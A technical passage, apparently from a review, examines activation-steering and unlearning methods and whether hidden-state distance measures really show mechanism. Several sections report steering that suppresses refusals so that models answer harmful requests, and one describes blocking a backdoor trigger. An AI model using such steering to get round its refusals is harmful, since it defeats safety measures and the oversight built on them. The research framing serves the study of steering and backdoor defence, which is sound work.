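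The difference that D leaves lies in a direction that does not affect the later layers' output. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioural null-space. For any vector v in this set, f(h + v) = f(h) for every state h under study. They consider such differences harmless for claims about the later computation as a whole, but not necessarily for claims about its individual steps.

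Language models are much more sensitive to changes in some hidden-state directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early hidden states towards various directions without changing their length, and measured the response later in the model. Measured by the change in the predicted next token, the models were up to about 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others. Small changes generally had little effect, which supports relying on approximate matches. But the models responded more strongly to directions built from contrasting prompts, for concepts such as gender or wealth, than to equal mixtures of two such directions. A remaining mismatch may therefore do the most damage along concept directions, which matter most for steering.

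A useful value of L is hard to obtain for a whole language model. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that the attention layers in its architecture are only locally Lipschitz, so the constant holds only over a bounded region of states. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), a model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, the distance would have to be below 10⁻²⁶⁵ to guarantee that a probability changes by less than 0.1. The real sensitivity is surely far lower, since such bounds assume the worst case at every layer, but researchers have to measure it in the model they are steering.

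### Three uses of a small distance

Bringing steered states close to a reference can be useful, for example as a training objective, even when the closeness isn't evidence about the mechanism. Heyman and Vandeputte train edits whose strength varies by token. One of their objectives minimizes the squared difference from the prompted states, summed over the edited layer and all later ones. The other doesn't use the hidden states and maximizes the probability of the prompted response. It can work better for traits whose prompted effect doesn't fit the researchers' assumptions, such as the assumption that the effect lies along a single direction. Either objective is justified if the resulting model behaves well.

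Grant and colleagues used closeness similarly for distributed alignment search. In a small synthetic classification task, they trained the search to bring swapped states close to natural ones with the same variable values, instead of training it on the output. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while swap accuracy stayed above 99%. The subspaces also transferred better to a new set of classes. They caution that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

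Closeness can also protect fluency. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, start from the problem that one fixed α is too weak for some inputs and garbles the text for others. They collect the last-token states of prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour, reduce them to the principal components that explain 40% of the variance, and compute each state's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The 95th percentile of these distances becomes the limit ε. At each steered token, they then choose

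α = the largest value for which d(h + αv) ≤ ε

where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the target mean in the reduced space. Since d² is quadratic in α, the solution follows from the quadratic formula. If no α brings the state within the limit, the method uses the one that brings it closest. It steers only at layers where the steering vector separates the two behaviours well.

Suppose the reduced space has two dimensions, rescaled so that the target states have mean (0, 0) and standard deviation 1 in every direction. If they are Gaussian, the distance limit ε is about 2.45. A state at (−5, 1) with v = (4, 0) moves to (−5 + 4α, 1). It is closest to the target mean at α = 1.25, where its distance is 1, but the method uses α = 1.81, where the distance is 2.45. A state at (−5, 3) never comes within ε of the mean, so the method uses α = 1.25, where the state is closest.

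Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models and three open-ended tasks, including refusal. They scored steering by the share of unwanted answers it corrected, with negative scores if it made good answers worse, and used perplexity to measure how implausible the text was. Averaged over models and tasks, In-Distribution Steering scored 0.54 with a perplexity of 4.7. Adding the difference of means with α = 1 scored 0.32 with a perplexity of 4.3. MERA, a method that adapts α without this limit, scored 0.18 with a perplexity of 7.7. The limit seems to allow much stronger steering with a small loss of fluency.

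These results would be poor evidence that the steered states reproduce the target states. The method pushes each state as far as the limit allows, so every state that can reach the target region ends up on its boundary, while 95% of the target states lie within it. Raising the limit also slightly improved steering on Gemma-2-2B. That makes sense if the limit is there to prevent garbled text, but it would be odd if steering worked by matching the target distribution as closely as possible.

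Researchers need all four premises only when they use a small distance as evidence of mechanism. The robot experiments show how easily one of these premises can fail. A robot succeeding at a task receives different camera images from one that is failing, and its hidden states will partly reflect those images. Steered successes could therefore resemble unsteered ones because the robot is succeeding, regardless of how the edit produced that success. To rule this out, researchers could compare the states immediately after the first edit, before the robot's actions have changed what it sees.

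## Steering methods that match distributions

Several recent steering methods explicitly aim to match hidden-state distributions. They learn a map T from the hidden states of texts that lack a concept (the source) to those of texts that have it (the target). If h is a random source state, T(h) should have the same distribution as the target states.

Many maps can make one set of hidden states match the distribution of another, including maps that scramble other information. Most methods therefore look for the one that moves the states as little as possible, called the optimal transport map. Its mean squared displacement is the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets.

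### One coordinate at a time

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, point out that ordinary steering vectors are a special case. Between two Gaussians in one dimension, the optimal transport map is

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a)

where m_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the source, and m_b and σ_b are those of the target. If the standard deviations are equal, the map simply adds m_b − m_a. Adding the difference of means is therefore optimal transport on the assumption that the two sets have the same shape. In Gemma2-2B, the standard deviations for toxic and non-toxic sentences differed.

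Their own method, Activation Transport (ACT), fits a separate straight line for each coordinate. It averages the coordinate over the tokens of each sentence, sorts the source and target values, pairs them in order, and fits the line by least squares. Suppose the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 2, 6 and 10. The line T(a) = 4a − 2 maps each source value exactly to its target. Adding the difference in means to the source values instead gives 5, 6 and 7, which have the right mean but too little spread. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each value moves towards T(a).

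ACT fits its maps layer by layer, with the earlier maps already applied, because they change the later layers' inputs. When used to reduce toxicity, it leaves unchanged any value outside the range of the source sample, where the fitted line would be a guess.

ACT treats each coordinate separately, so it can't match the relations between coordinates. For example, if source states have the form (x, x) and target states have the form (x, −x), where x is standard normal, each coordinate already has the right distribution and ACT changes nothing. But the squared Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 4.

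Rodríguez and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. It reduced toxicity by a factor of up to 7.5 in Gemma2-2B and 4.3 in Llama3-8B, with little effect on perplexity or on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. These results support the output claim, and the method plausibly achieved them by matching the spread as well as the mean.

### All layers at once, or one cluster at a time

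Fitting one layer after another still doesn't account for how each map affects later layers. *LinEAS* trains all the maps together, using a single distributional loss that covers every layer. An optional penalty keeps the number of edited neurons small. The method needs only a handful of unpaired texts, and it reduced toxicity more than similar methods.

A match across many layers can be better evidence of mechanism than a match at one, but only if it includes later layers that the method neither edits nor trains to match. The states at those layers include the model's response to the edit. If training adjusts the edits until the later states match too, their closeness doesn't show that the model would have produced them by itself.

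*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the source states and the target states each form a single cluster. Its method, CHaRS, divides each set into clusters and solves a small transport problem to match source clusters to target clusters. It then moves each state by a weighted average of the shifts between cluster centres, with more weight on source clusters near the state.

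Suppose two equally large source clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and the target clusters have centres at (0, 4) and (10, −4). Both sets have mean (5, 0), so the difference of means is zero and adding it changes nothing. The matching with the least total movement shifts the first source cluster up by 4 and the second down by 4.

A classifier rated 4.80% of Llama3-8B's unsteered texts as toxic, compared with 1.93% under ACT and 1.23% under CHaRS. ACT reduced the toxic share by a factor of 2.5 here, much less than the best reduction that Rodríguez and colleagues reported for the same model.

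CHaRS assumes that matched clusters have the same shape. Abdullaev and colleagues also tried a version in which each cluster has its own spread along each coordinate. This version did not steer better, possibly because they had too few samples to estimate the spreads.

A more revealing experiment varied how the clusters were matched. It steered Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states for harmful requests toward those for harmless ones, to make the model answer the harmful requests. A single steering vector succeeded on 91% of them. With five clusters on each side, the success rate was 95% with optimal transport, 77% when each cluster was matched to its nearest neighbour, and 42% when every source cluster was spread evenly over all the target clusters.

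If the clusters were equally large and clearly separate, spreading each source cluster evenly over the target would move its centre to the target's overall mean. The means would match as well as with the single vector, but the success rate would be less than half as high. A distance that includes covariances would at least detect the lost spread between clusters.

### The cost of a full match

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, apply transport to robot policies, models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. To make a robot move more slowly, they recorded hidden states in the part of the model that generates movements and took those with the fastest predicted movements as the source and those with the slowest as the target. During a run, a linear classifier checks whether a state still looks fast. If it does, the method finds the nearest stored source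 state P(h) and sets

h′ = (1 − α)h + αT(P(h))

With α = 1, the steered state depends only on the stored state and not on the original state h, which should bring the steered states closest to the target set. This setting slowed the robots strongly, but they failed more of their tasks. Khayatan and colleagues therefore use α = 0.5, which puts each state halfway between h and its value at α = 1. On a set of long tasks, α = 0.5 slowed the robot significantly, and the success rate fell from 96% to 90%.

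The setting that works best therefore stops short of fully matching the distributions. Khayatan and colleagues attribute the failures to deviation from the original state. That makes sense if the state also carries information about the task, such as where an object is, because a typical slow state can come from a different situation.

The evidence about matching in *DiMaS* is a two-dimensional projection in which the fast states, after a constant shift, still don't match the distribution of the slow states. This proves that the distributions also differ in the full space, but a match in the projection would not prove that they are the same there.

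### FlowSteer and SEAL

Li and colleagues report much fuller measurements for their method, FlowSteer. It builds on SEAL, an earlier method for shortening a model's reasoning. SEAL divides the reasoning into steps at the blank lines and uses keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" to pick out steps that reflect on earlier work or change the approach. The states at the blank lines after these steps form the source, and those after steps that carry the solution forward form the target. SEAL then adds the difference of means at every blank line.

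FlowSteer learns a nonlinear map from the same states through flow matching, a technique from image generation. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a source state x₀, a target state x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tx₁ on the straight line between them.
3. Train a small network to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from x_t and t.

Lines between different pairs can pass through the same point, where the network learns their average velocity. To steer a state, the method starts at that state and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. If the network learned the average velocities perfectly, this would carry the source distribution exactly onto the target.

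In practice, some states got stuck in regions where the two sets lie close together and the predicted velocities are small. Li and colleagues therefore add a push, which they call guidance, in the direction

g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(μ₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(μ₀ − x)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the target and μ₀ and Σ₀ those of the source. It points towards states that are more probable under a Gaussian fitted to the target and less probable under one fitted to the source. With this term added, the guarantee of an exact match no longer applies, so only measurement can show how close the match is.

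The table gives the distances to the target states. MMD is multiplied by 1,000, and FID is the Fréchet distance between hidden states. Accuracy and tokens per answer are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

| Model | Steering | MMD | FID | KID | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | None | 564.6 | 8,227 | 1,137.5 | 44.2% | 6,936 |
| R1-1.5B | SEAL | 386.2 | 4,640 | 69.8 | 56.5% | 5,341 |
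| R1-1.5B | FlowSteer | 98.0 | 690 | 11.4 | 58.0% | 5,083 |
| R1-7B | None | 577.1 | 22,785 | 1,609.5 | 68.5% | 5,327 |
| R1-7B | SEAL | 517.0 | 17,158 | 189.4 | 73.1% | 4,605 |
| R1-7B | FlowSteer | 105.3 | 4,701 | 25.3 | 74.5% | 4,181 |
| QwQ-32B | None | 652.9 | 67,647 | 33,951.7 | 81.4% | 5,446 |
| QwQ-32B | SEAL | 539.9 | 44,988 | 766.6 | 82.4% | 5,072 |
| QwQ-32B | FlowSteer | 60.4 | 5,658 | 293.1 | 87.1% | 4,922 |

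FlowSteer comes closest to the target distribution on every distance measure, and it has the higher average accuracy and the shorter answers in all three models. This ranking is consistent with the "strong quantitative explanation" that Li and colleagues see in the distances.

The sizes of the differences in MMD and accuracy correspond less closely. On R1-1.5B, FlowSteer's MMD is about a quarter of SEAL's, but its accuracy is only 1.5 percentage points higher. Across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, FlowSteer is more accurate in ten, SEAL in two, and they tie in three. SEAL is more accurate on GSM8K (school mathematics) with R1-1.5B, at 81.0% against 80.1%, and on MATH500 with QwQ-32B, at 92.8% against 91.0%.

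FlowSteer's largest lead in average accuracy, on QwQ-32B, comes almost entirely from two small sets of competition problems. On one of them, the 30-problem AIME24, FlowSteer scored 76.7% and SEAL scored 60.0%, a difference of five problems in a single run.

One can also ask how much of FlowSteer's improvement over the unsteered model SEAL already achieves.

| Model | MMD | FID | KID | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
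|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 38% | 48% | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| R1-7B | 13% | 31% | 90% | 77% | 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 37% | 99% | 18% | 71% |

The share for accuracy is closest to the share for KID in the two R1 models and to the share for MMD in QwQ-32B. This doesn't refute the explanation, because performance need not improve in proportion to distance. But none of the three distances tracks accuracy across all three models, and someone who chose the distance after seeing the accuracy could make either pattern look convincing.

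The distances that Li and colleagues measured also don't cover two things that happen during steering. They applied each map to stored source states, but when a model is solving a problem, both methods edit the state at every blank line, including those after steps that already count as target steps. Each edit also changes the text that follows, and with it the later states.

### Why MMD and KID disagree

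On R1-1.5B, SEAL's constant shift closes 94% of the gap between the distributions as measured by KID, but only 32% as measured by MMD.

Some of this probably comes from a difference in units. KID is a squared MMD, while the paper's appendix describes MMD as a distance between means in a kernel's feature space, which suggests that the table reports MMD unsquared. Squaring the MMD values would turn the 32% reduction into 53%.

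The kernels probably account for much of the rest. For KID, Li and colleagues use the cubic polynomial kernel. For MMD, they give a "kernel variance" without naming the kernel, though the term suggests a Gaussian. In one dimension, expanding the cubic kernel gives

KID = 3(ΔE[x])² + 3(ΔE[x²])² + (ΔE[x³])²

where Δ is the difference between the two sets. These averages are taken around zero and not around the mean, so if a coordinate's values lie far from zero, a small difference in the mean makes a huge difference to the average cube.

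Suppose a coordinate has mean 8 and standard deviation 1 in the source, and mean 10 and standard deviation 3 in the target. Adding 2 to the source equates the means but leaves its standard deviation at a third of the target's. KID falls by 89%, while MMD falls by only 26% if it uses a Gaussian kernel whose variance is the squared shift, which is roughly the setting Li and colleagues use. This contrast, from the same edit on the same data, is much like the one in their results.

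The very large activations in these models can lie far from zero, so KID may mostly reflect whether the means of those coordinates match, and SEAL's shift matches those means.

### Matches that come by construction

With α = 1, SEAL's shift would make the group means exactly equal even if the states were divided by a meaningless criterion, such as whether a reasoning step has an even number of letters.

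The Fréchet distance also falls automatically, by exactly ‖v‖², the squared length of the steering vector, because a constant shift leaves the covariances unchanged. SEAL lowered it by about 3,600, 5,600 and 22,700 in the three models, roughly in line with the values of ‖v‖² implied by Li and colleagues' kernel variances. This drop depends only on the vector's length, so it would be the same even if the vector had no effect on the later layers.

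FlowSteer's match is less automatic, since a network can fail to learn the map. Without robust scaling and a loss that limits the influence of outliers, it did fail, and accuracy on R1-1.5B fell below 2% on every benchmark. But the network is trained to carry the source onto the target, and the distances measure whether it does, so they are not a fully independent test of the method.

Li and colleagues also computed the distances on states from the same MATH training problems they had used to fit both methods. Their batch sizes and iteration counts imply that the flow network went through its data about 1,000 times for the smallest model and 1,400 times for the largest. In the extreme case, a lookup table that replaced each stored source state with a stored target state could have a distance of zero on these data and be useless on new problems.

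FlowSteer improves accuracy on other mathematics problems and on code, so it is clearly better than a lookup table. These results show that its effect on the output generalizes, but not whether the match between hidden-state distributions, which is supposed to explain that effect, also generalizes.

Some fairly cheap controls would help:

- Compute the distances on new problems, including the coding problems, and compare them with the distance between two halves of the target set. This would show how much of the match survives outside the data used for fitting.
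- Fit the same method to a division of the steps that has nothing to do with concise reasoning, such as steps from the first and second halves of a solution. If the method closes the gap just as well and the answers get no shorter, closing a gap cannot by itself explain the shorter answers.
- Replace each source state with a randomly chosen target state. The distributions then match almost perfectly, but the information about the particular problem is gone. If accuracy collapses, a good steering method must preserve something that the distances do not measure.
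- Measure distance and accuracy together while varying the method. Without guidance, FlowSteer's accuracy on AIME24 with R1-1.5B was 13.3%, compared with 33.3% with it. If closeness explains performance, guidance should also bring the states much closer to the target. Li and colleagues' distances cover only the complete method, so this comparison is missing.

The last control could be extended to the strength of the guidance, which Li and colleagues varied from 0.1 to 2.0. Accuracy often declined at 2.0, so if the distance kept falling there, it would not be measuring what makes the method work.

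### Separation as a predictor of steering success

The evidence is better for using these measures on unsteered states to predict how well a steering vector will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* defines steerability as the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the desired answer over the undesired one. Steerability has an overall correlation of 0.76 with the signal-to-noise ratio, which therefore accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation is between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of the six models and remains 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer, but the rank correlation drops to 0.56 when controlling for the dataset.

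Vector length could explain part of this relation. If the steering vectors keep their original lengths, a longer vector moves the states further at the same strength, and its squared length is also the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. But the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference within each pair of contrasting examples, which ignores the vector's length, correlates with steerability almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

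Braun found the same pattern for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets. When the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger average effect and backfired on fewer questions. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of states were well separated along the steering vector. He measured this with

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the groups' mean positions along the vector and s₊² and s₋² their variances. Two groups can have a low d′ and still be easy for a linear classifier to separate in some other direction.

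Well-separated sets seem to steer better because they give a better estimate of the concept's direction. In an experiment with artificial data, *Signatures of Steerability* builds states from a known concept direction plus a random mixture of other directions, then computes the usual difference of means. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction.

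This lends some support to the premise that the concept is what sets the reference states apart. It is much weaker evidence about whether the later layers treat steered states as they treat reference states. The paper cautions that its results are correlational and that the model may not use the separation at all. In both studies, success is associated with a large distance between two natural sets of states before steering, whereas the argument from matching states relies on a small distance between steered and reference states afterwards. Evidence that the first distance predicts success doesn't show that the second does.

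Outside language models, separation between hidden states can fail even to predict whether steering will work. In one of Khayatan and colleagues' robot policies, a linear classifier distinguished fast from slow states with nearly 100% accuracy in the later stages of generating a movement. Yet shifting states in that part of the model along a direction fitted to predict speed did not control speed reliably. With the linear methods they tested, attempts to speed the robot up and attempts to slow it down often changed its speed in the same way.

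## Suppressing a concept

To suppress a concept, researchers edit hidden states so that the model stops expressing or using it, for instance to make its text less toxic. They then compare the edited states with reference states from something that lacks the concept, such as non-toxic text or a model that never learned it. The concept may still be present even if the edited states look like the reference states.

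Even when the hidden-state distributions match, the states may still contain the concept in a form that the measure doesn't detect. The concept may be intact in the middle layers but blocked before it reaches the output. Or the edit may have replaced it with another concept. In all of these cases the model would stop mentioning the concept, but its behavior could differ on new inputs or after further training.

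### Matching means and covariances

Singh and colleagues distinguish steering from erasure, which makes states with and without a concept indistinguishable. They point out that erasing toxicity could backfire, because a model that can't tell toxic text from non-toxic text might write more of it. They therefore edit only the states that have the concept. Their first edit adds the difference of means, which is the smallest affine edit (multiplying by a matrix and adding a vector) that makes the means equal and so defeats every linear classifier. Their second edit, MiMiC, also matches the covariances:

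h′ = μ₀ + W(h − μ₁), with W = Σ₁^(−½)(Σ₁^½ Σ₀ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^(−½)

where μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the states with the concept, and μ₀ and Σ₀ are those of the states without it. Unlike ACT, MiMiC also matches the correlations between coordinates. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.6 with the concept and −0.6 without it. MiMiC halves each state's deviation along the diagonal (1, 1) and doubles it along (1, −1), which gives exactly the right correlation.

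Singh and colleagues' warning that nonlinear classifiers may still recover the concept also holds after the covariances match. Suppose the states are equally likely to be any of the four listed:

- With the concept: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1)
- Without it: (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2)

Both sets have mean (0, 0), variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation, so MiMiC leaves every state as it is. Yet the sum

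max(0, x − 1.2) + max(0, −x − 1.2) + max(0, y − 1.2) + max(0, −y − 1.2)

is 0 for every state with the concept and about 0.21 for every state without it. Each term is the output of a simple artificial neuron, so a later layer could easily compute this sum and use the concept, although the Fréchet distance between the two sets is zero.

Even a linear classifier can still treat two groups differently after their means match. Singh and colleagues took hidden states for short biographies, steered the states for men towards those for women, and trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Within each profession, they compared the share of correct predictions for men with the share for women. For Llama2-7b, the typical gap was 0.143 before steering, 0.139 after matching the means and 0.085 after matching the covariances as well. Matching the means over all biographies probably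 helped so little because the means for men and women within a profession, such as nursing, can still differ.

Singh and colleagues also steered GPT-2 (large) away from toxic text, editing only states that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. For each prompt, they scored the most toxic of 25 continuations. The average score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with matched means and to 0.29 with matched covariances. Perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7, respectively. As with ACT and LinEAS, the text became less toxic, but this doesn't show whether the model still represents toxicity.

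### Replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, replace a concept on purpose, and they deliberately avoid matching whole distributions. In their view, full matching suits tasks where the statistics of the two classes completely describe the desired change. Turning horses into motorcycles is not such a task, because a full match would also give the horse states the spread of the motorcycle states in directions that have nothing to do with either. MidSteer instead looks for the affine edit that changes the states least while meeting a single condition:

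Cov(Ah + b, Z₁) = Cov(h, Z₂)

Z₁ is 1 for horse prompts and 0 for all others, and Z₂ is the equivalent label for motorcycle prompts. The edited states must have the same covariance with Z₁ as the original states had with Z₂. If Z₂ is constant, the right-hand side is zero and the edit becomes LEACE, an earlier method for erasing a concept with the smallest possible affine change. Zero covariance with a yes-or-no label implies that the two class means are equal, so for erasure the constraint is again the mean-matching condition.

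For states with mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations, the solution is

h′ = h + (u₂ − u₁)(u₁·h)/‖u₁‖²

where u₁ and u₂ are the covariances of h with Z₁ and Z₂. With u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), a horse state (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), and a motorcycle state (0, 3) stays where it is. The usual way to switch concepts reflects the state across the plane halfway between them, which would also turn (0, 3) into (3, 0).

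The image generator SDXL behaved much like this example. Gaintseva and colleagues used an image–text model to score how well each picture matched "horse" and "motorcycle". On horse prompts, MidSteer lowered the horse score from 71.0 to 51.2 and raised the motorcycle score from 49.1 to 68.7. On motorcycle prompts, the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer but fell to about 53 with the two methods that swap the concepts.

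The horse score alone could not have revealed the replacement. After steering, it was about the same as for ordinary motorcycle pictures (51.8), as one would expect whether the horse had disappeared or turned into something else. Detecting a replacement requires measuring the concepts that might have taken the old one's place. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness, the toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 but the helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the steering partly suppressed toxicity, with no sign that helpfulness had replaced it.

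### Matching the output distribution

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, match the model's outputs instead of its hidden states. Their hypothesis is that effective steering should identify and manipulate the model's own concept features, whereas training a vector to force preferred answers leads to overfitting and unnatural text. Their method, Concept DAS (CDAS), learns one direction w of length 1 and sets the state's coordinate along it to a value a:

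h′ = h + (a − w·h)w

The value a comes from another run of the model, as in distributed alignment search. Training uses a prompt x without the concept, a prompt x_c with it, and a response to each, y and y_c. It combines two comparisons:

1. To add the concept, run x followed by y_c, with the coordinate along w taken from the x_c run. At each response token, compare the next-token probabilities with those of the unedited x_c run.
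2. To suppress it, run x_c followed by y, with the coordinate taken from the x run. Compare the probabilities with those of the unedited x run.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over tokens and summed over both directions. Ordinary DAS maximizes the probability of a single correct output, but open-ended text seldom has one. Bao notes on a poster for the paper that the method can also be seen as distilling prompts into steering vectors.

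Bao and colleagues tested CDAS on AxBench, a large steering benchmark where higher scores are better. RePS is a rival method that trains on preferences between responses.

| Model and layer | CDAS, factor 1 | CDAS, tuned factor | RePS | Difference of means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.121 | 0.631 | 0.756 | 0.297 | 0.698 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.127 | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.178 | 0.731 |
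| 9B, layer 20 | 0.238 | 0.992 | 0.892 | 0.322 | 1.075 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.120 | 0.518 | 0.624 | 0.158 | 1.072 |

These results don't clearly favour the hypothesis. CDAS and RePS each do better in two of the four comparisons, and one of the differences is only 0.002. CDAS also does well only with a tuned steering factor, although the method was partly meant to avoid such tuning.

The evidence from suppressing refusals is better. On Llama-3.1-8B, CDAS scored 91 out of 100 for suppression, compared with 80 for RePS, 16 for the difference of means and 1 for ordinary DAS. CDAS left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged, while RePS lowered it by about 36 points. But on the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, CDAS scored 30, while RePS scored 84.

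Bao and colleagues also use KL divergence to measure how closely the edited model keeps to its natural output distribution. CDAS had the lowest divergence in all three models they tested, including Phi-3.5-mini, where it mostly failed to suppress refusals. Staying close to natural outputs evidently doesn't guarantee that the edit works.

The strongest evidence for the hypothesis comes from a model with a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. Bao and colleagues fitted CDAS on prompts that elicited the behaviour without the real trigger. With CDAS applied, the real trigger produced the behaviour in only 6.68% of cases. This result would be less expected if CDAS had only learned to block responses to its training prompts.

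Unlike a distance between sets of hidden states, output matching compares runs prompt by prompt and includes the later layers. An edit would therefore do badly if it preserved the overall distribution but scrambled individual inputs, or if it didn't change what the later layers compute.

But an output match reveals little about what the hidden states still contain. CDAS changes only the coordinate along w, so everything perpendicular to w stays as the concept prompt produced it. If the concept is also present in those directions, the model could use it to answer a later question that the training responses didn't cover. Comparing hidden states can detect what remains of the concept even when it doesn't affect the current output. An output match also doesn't show that the edit uses the normal route, since DAS can exploit hidden pathways.

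### Comparisons with retrained models

The ideal reference for suppression is a model that never learned the concept. Researchers who study machine unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove the influence of some training data, often have such a reference because they can retrain a small model without those data. Steering usually doesn't change the weights, but a match with the reference supports the same inference.

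Because separately trained models can use different axes, *POUR* (2025) compares them with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations. Let X and Y hold the two models' hidden states for the same inputs, one row per input, with the mean subtracted from each column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of states is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and lower if the models arrange the inputs differently.

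In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven unlearning methods to remove one class of pictures from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They also retrained ten models without that class to see how much such models vary. On pictures from the removed class, pairs of retrained models had a centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar their hidden representations are, between about 0.78 and 0.84. Six of the seven methods reduced accuracy on the class to 0.02% or less, but none had a CKA with the retrained models above 0.63. One of them, SCRUB, had a CKA of 0.517, lower than the original classifier's 0.580.

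SCRUB would have looked much better in a comparison of means. It shifted the mean state for the removed class in nearly the same direction as retraining did (cosine 0.925). But for the classes it was supposed to keep, the cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for a retrained model held out as a check.

Some differences from a retrained model are so small that a minor choice in the calculation can change the conclusion. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) tested four unlearning methods on ten tabular datasets. They computed the cosine between each record's states in the unlearned and retrained models, then subtracted the median cosine for retained records from the mean for forgotten ones. The result was significantly below zero in 10 of 12 combinations of method and amount of data removed, although the outputs passed the usual checks. Under a simpler test, the difference was significant in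 all 12. But when they subtracted the mean for retained records instead of the median, the simpler test gave significant differences in only 3, and the sign reversed in 5.

A mismatch in hidden states also does not prove that unlearning failed. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026), unlearned models did not necessarily have hidden states closer to the retrained model's than the original model did. The paper concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the retrained model's states.

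A probe tests for the concept more directly, but its accuracy must also be compared with a baseline from a model retrained without the concept. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied linear probes to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. One unlearning method trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on random labels for the class to be removed. The classifier's accuracy on that class was then 0%, but a probe still recognized the class 92.5% of the time. The probe also succeeded 77.4% of the time in a retrained model that had never seen the class, presumably because features learned from other pictures were enough to separate it. The fair measure of what unlearning left behind is therefore the difference, about 15 percentage points. After two other unlearning methods, the probe recognized the class 67.1% and 61.8% of the time, less often than in the retrained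 model.

### Concepts that never reach the output

Gao and colleagues found that the hidden states for the removed class often remained distinct, but the final layer's weights no longer aligned with them. Retraining only that layer could suppress the class about as well as changing the whole network, so it was impossible to tell from the outputs whether only the final layer or the whole network had changed.

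*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a language model's final hidden state can hold any amount of information along some direction without affecting the next word. This happens when moving the state along that direction adds the same amount to every word's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To look for such information, they trained a decoder at each layer to generate the forgotten answers and tested it on questions held out from training. In one example from Llama2-7B, the unlearned model answered 2004, but a decoder at layer 28 produced the correct answer, 2005. RMU, a method that alters hidden states directly, had looked successful under linear probes, but the generative decoders recovered much of the information.

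Unlearning can also block a behavior while leaving the hidden states largely unchanged. In *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), unlearning with text alone in LLaVA, a model that takes both text and images, cut the success rate of harmful requests made through images from 86% to 1%. The states for those images still had a CKA of 0.95 with the original ones. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), the states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output.

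In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what the models had to learn and could follow the process in detail. Each symbol in the grammar has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansions.

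The share of deleted expansions in the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But replacing a permitted expansion in the context with a deleted synonym still had little effect on the hidden state. The models also still predicted correctly after contexts full of deleted expansions, so they could still interpret them. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to random drift in the weights. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the time to suppression but quadrupled the time until the states changed.

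This intermediate stage may be desirable when the aim is to reduce toxicity, since the model can still recognize toxic text but doesn't produce it. It is a problem when the aim is to remove private or dangerous knowledge.

### Return after light retraining

If a concept is gone from a model, teaching it again should take about as long as teaching it to a model that never had it. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned their models on five pictures from the removed class and counted the training epochs until accuracy on that class reached 90%.

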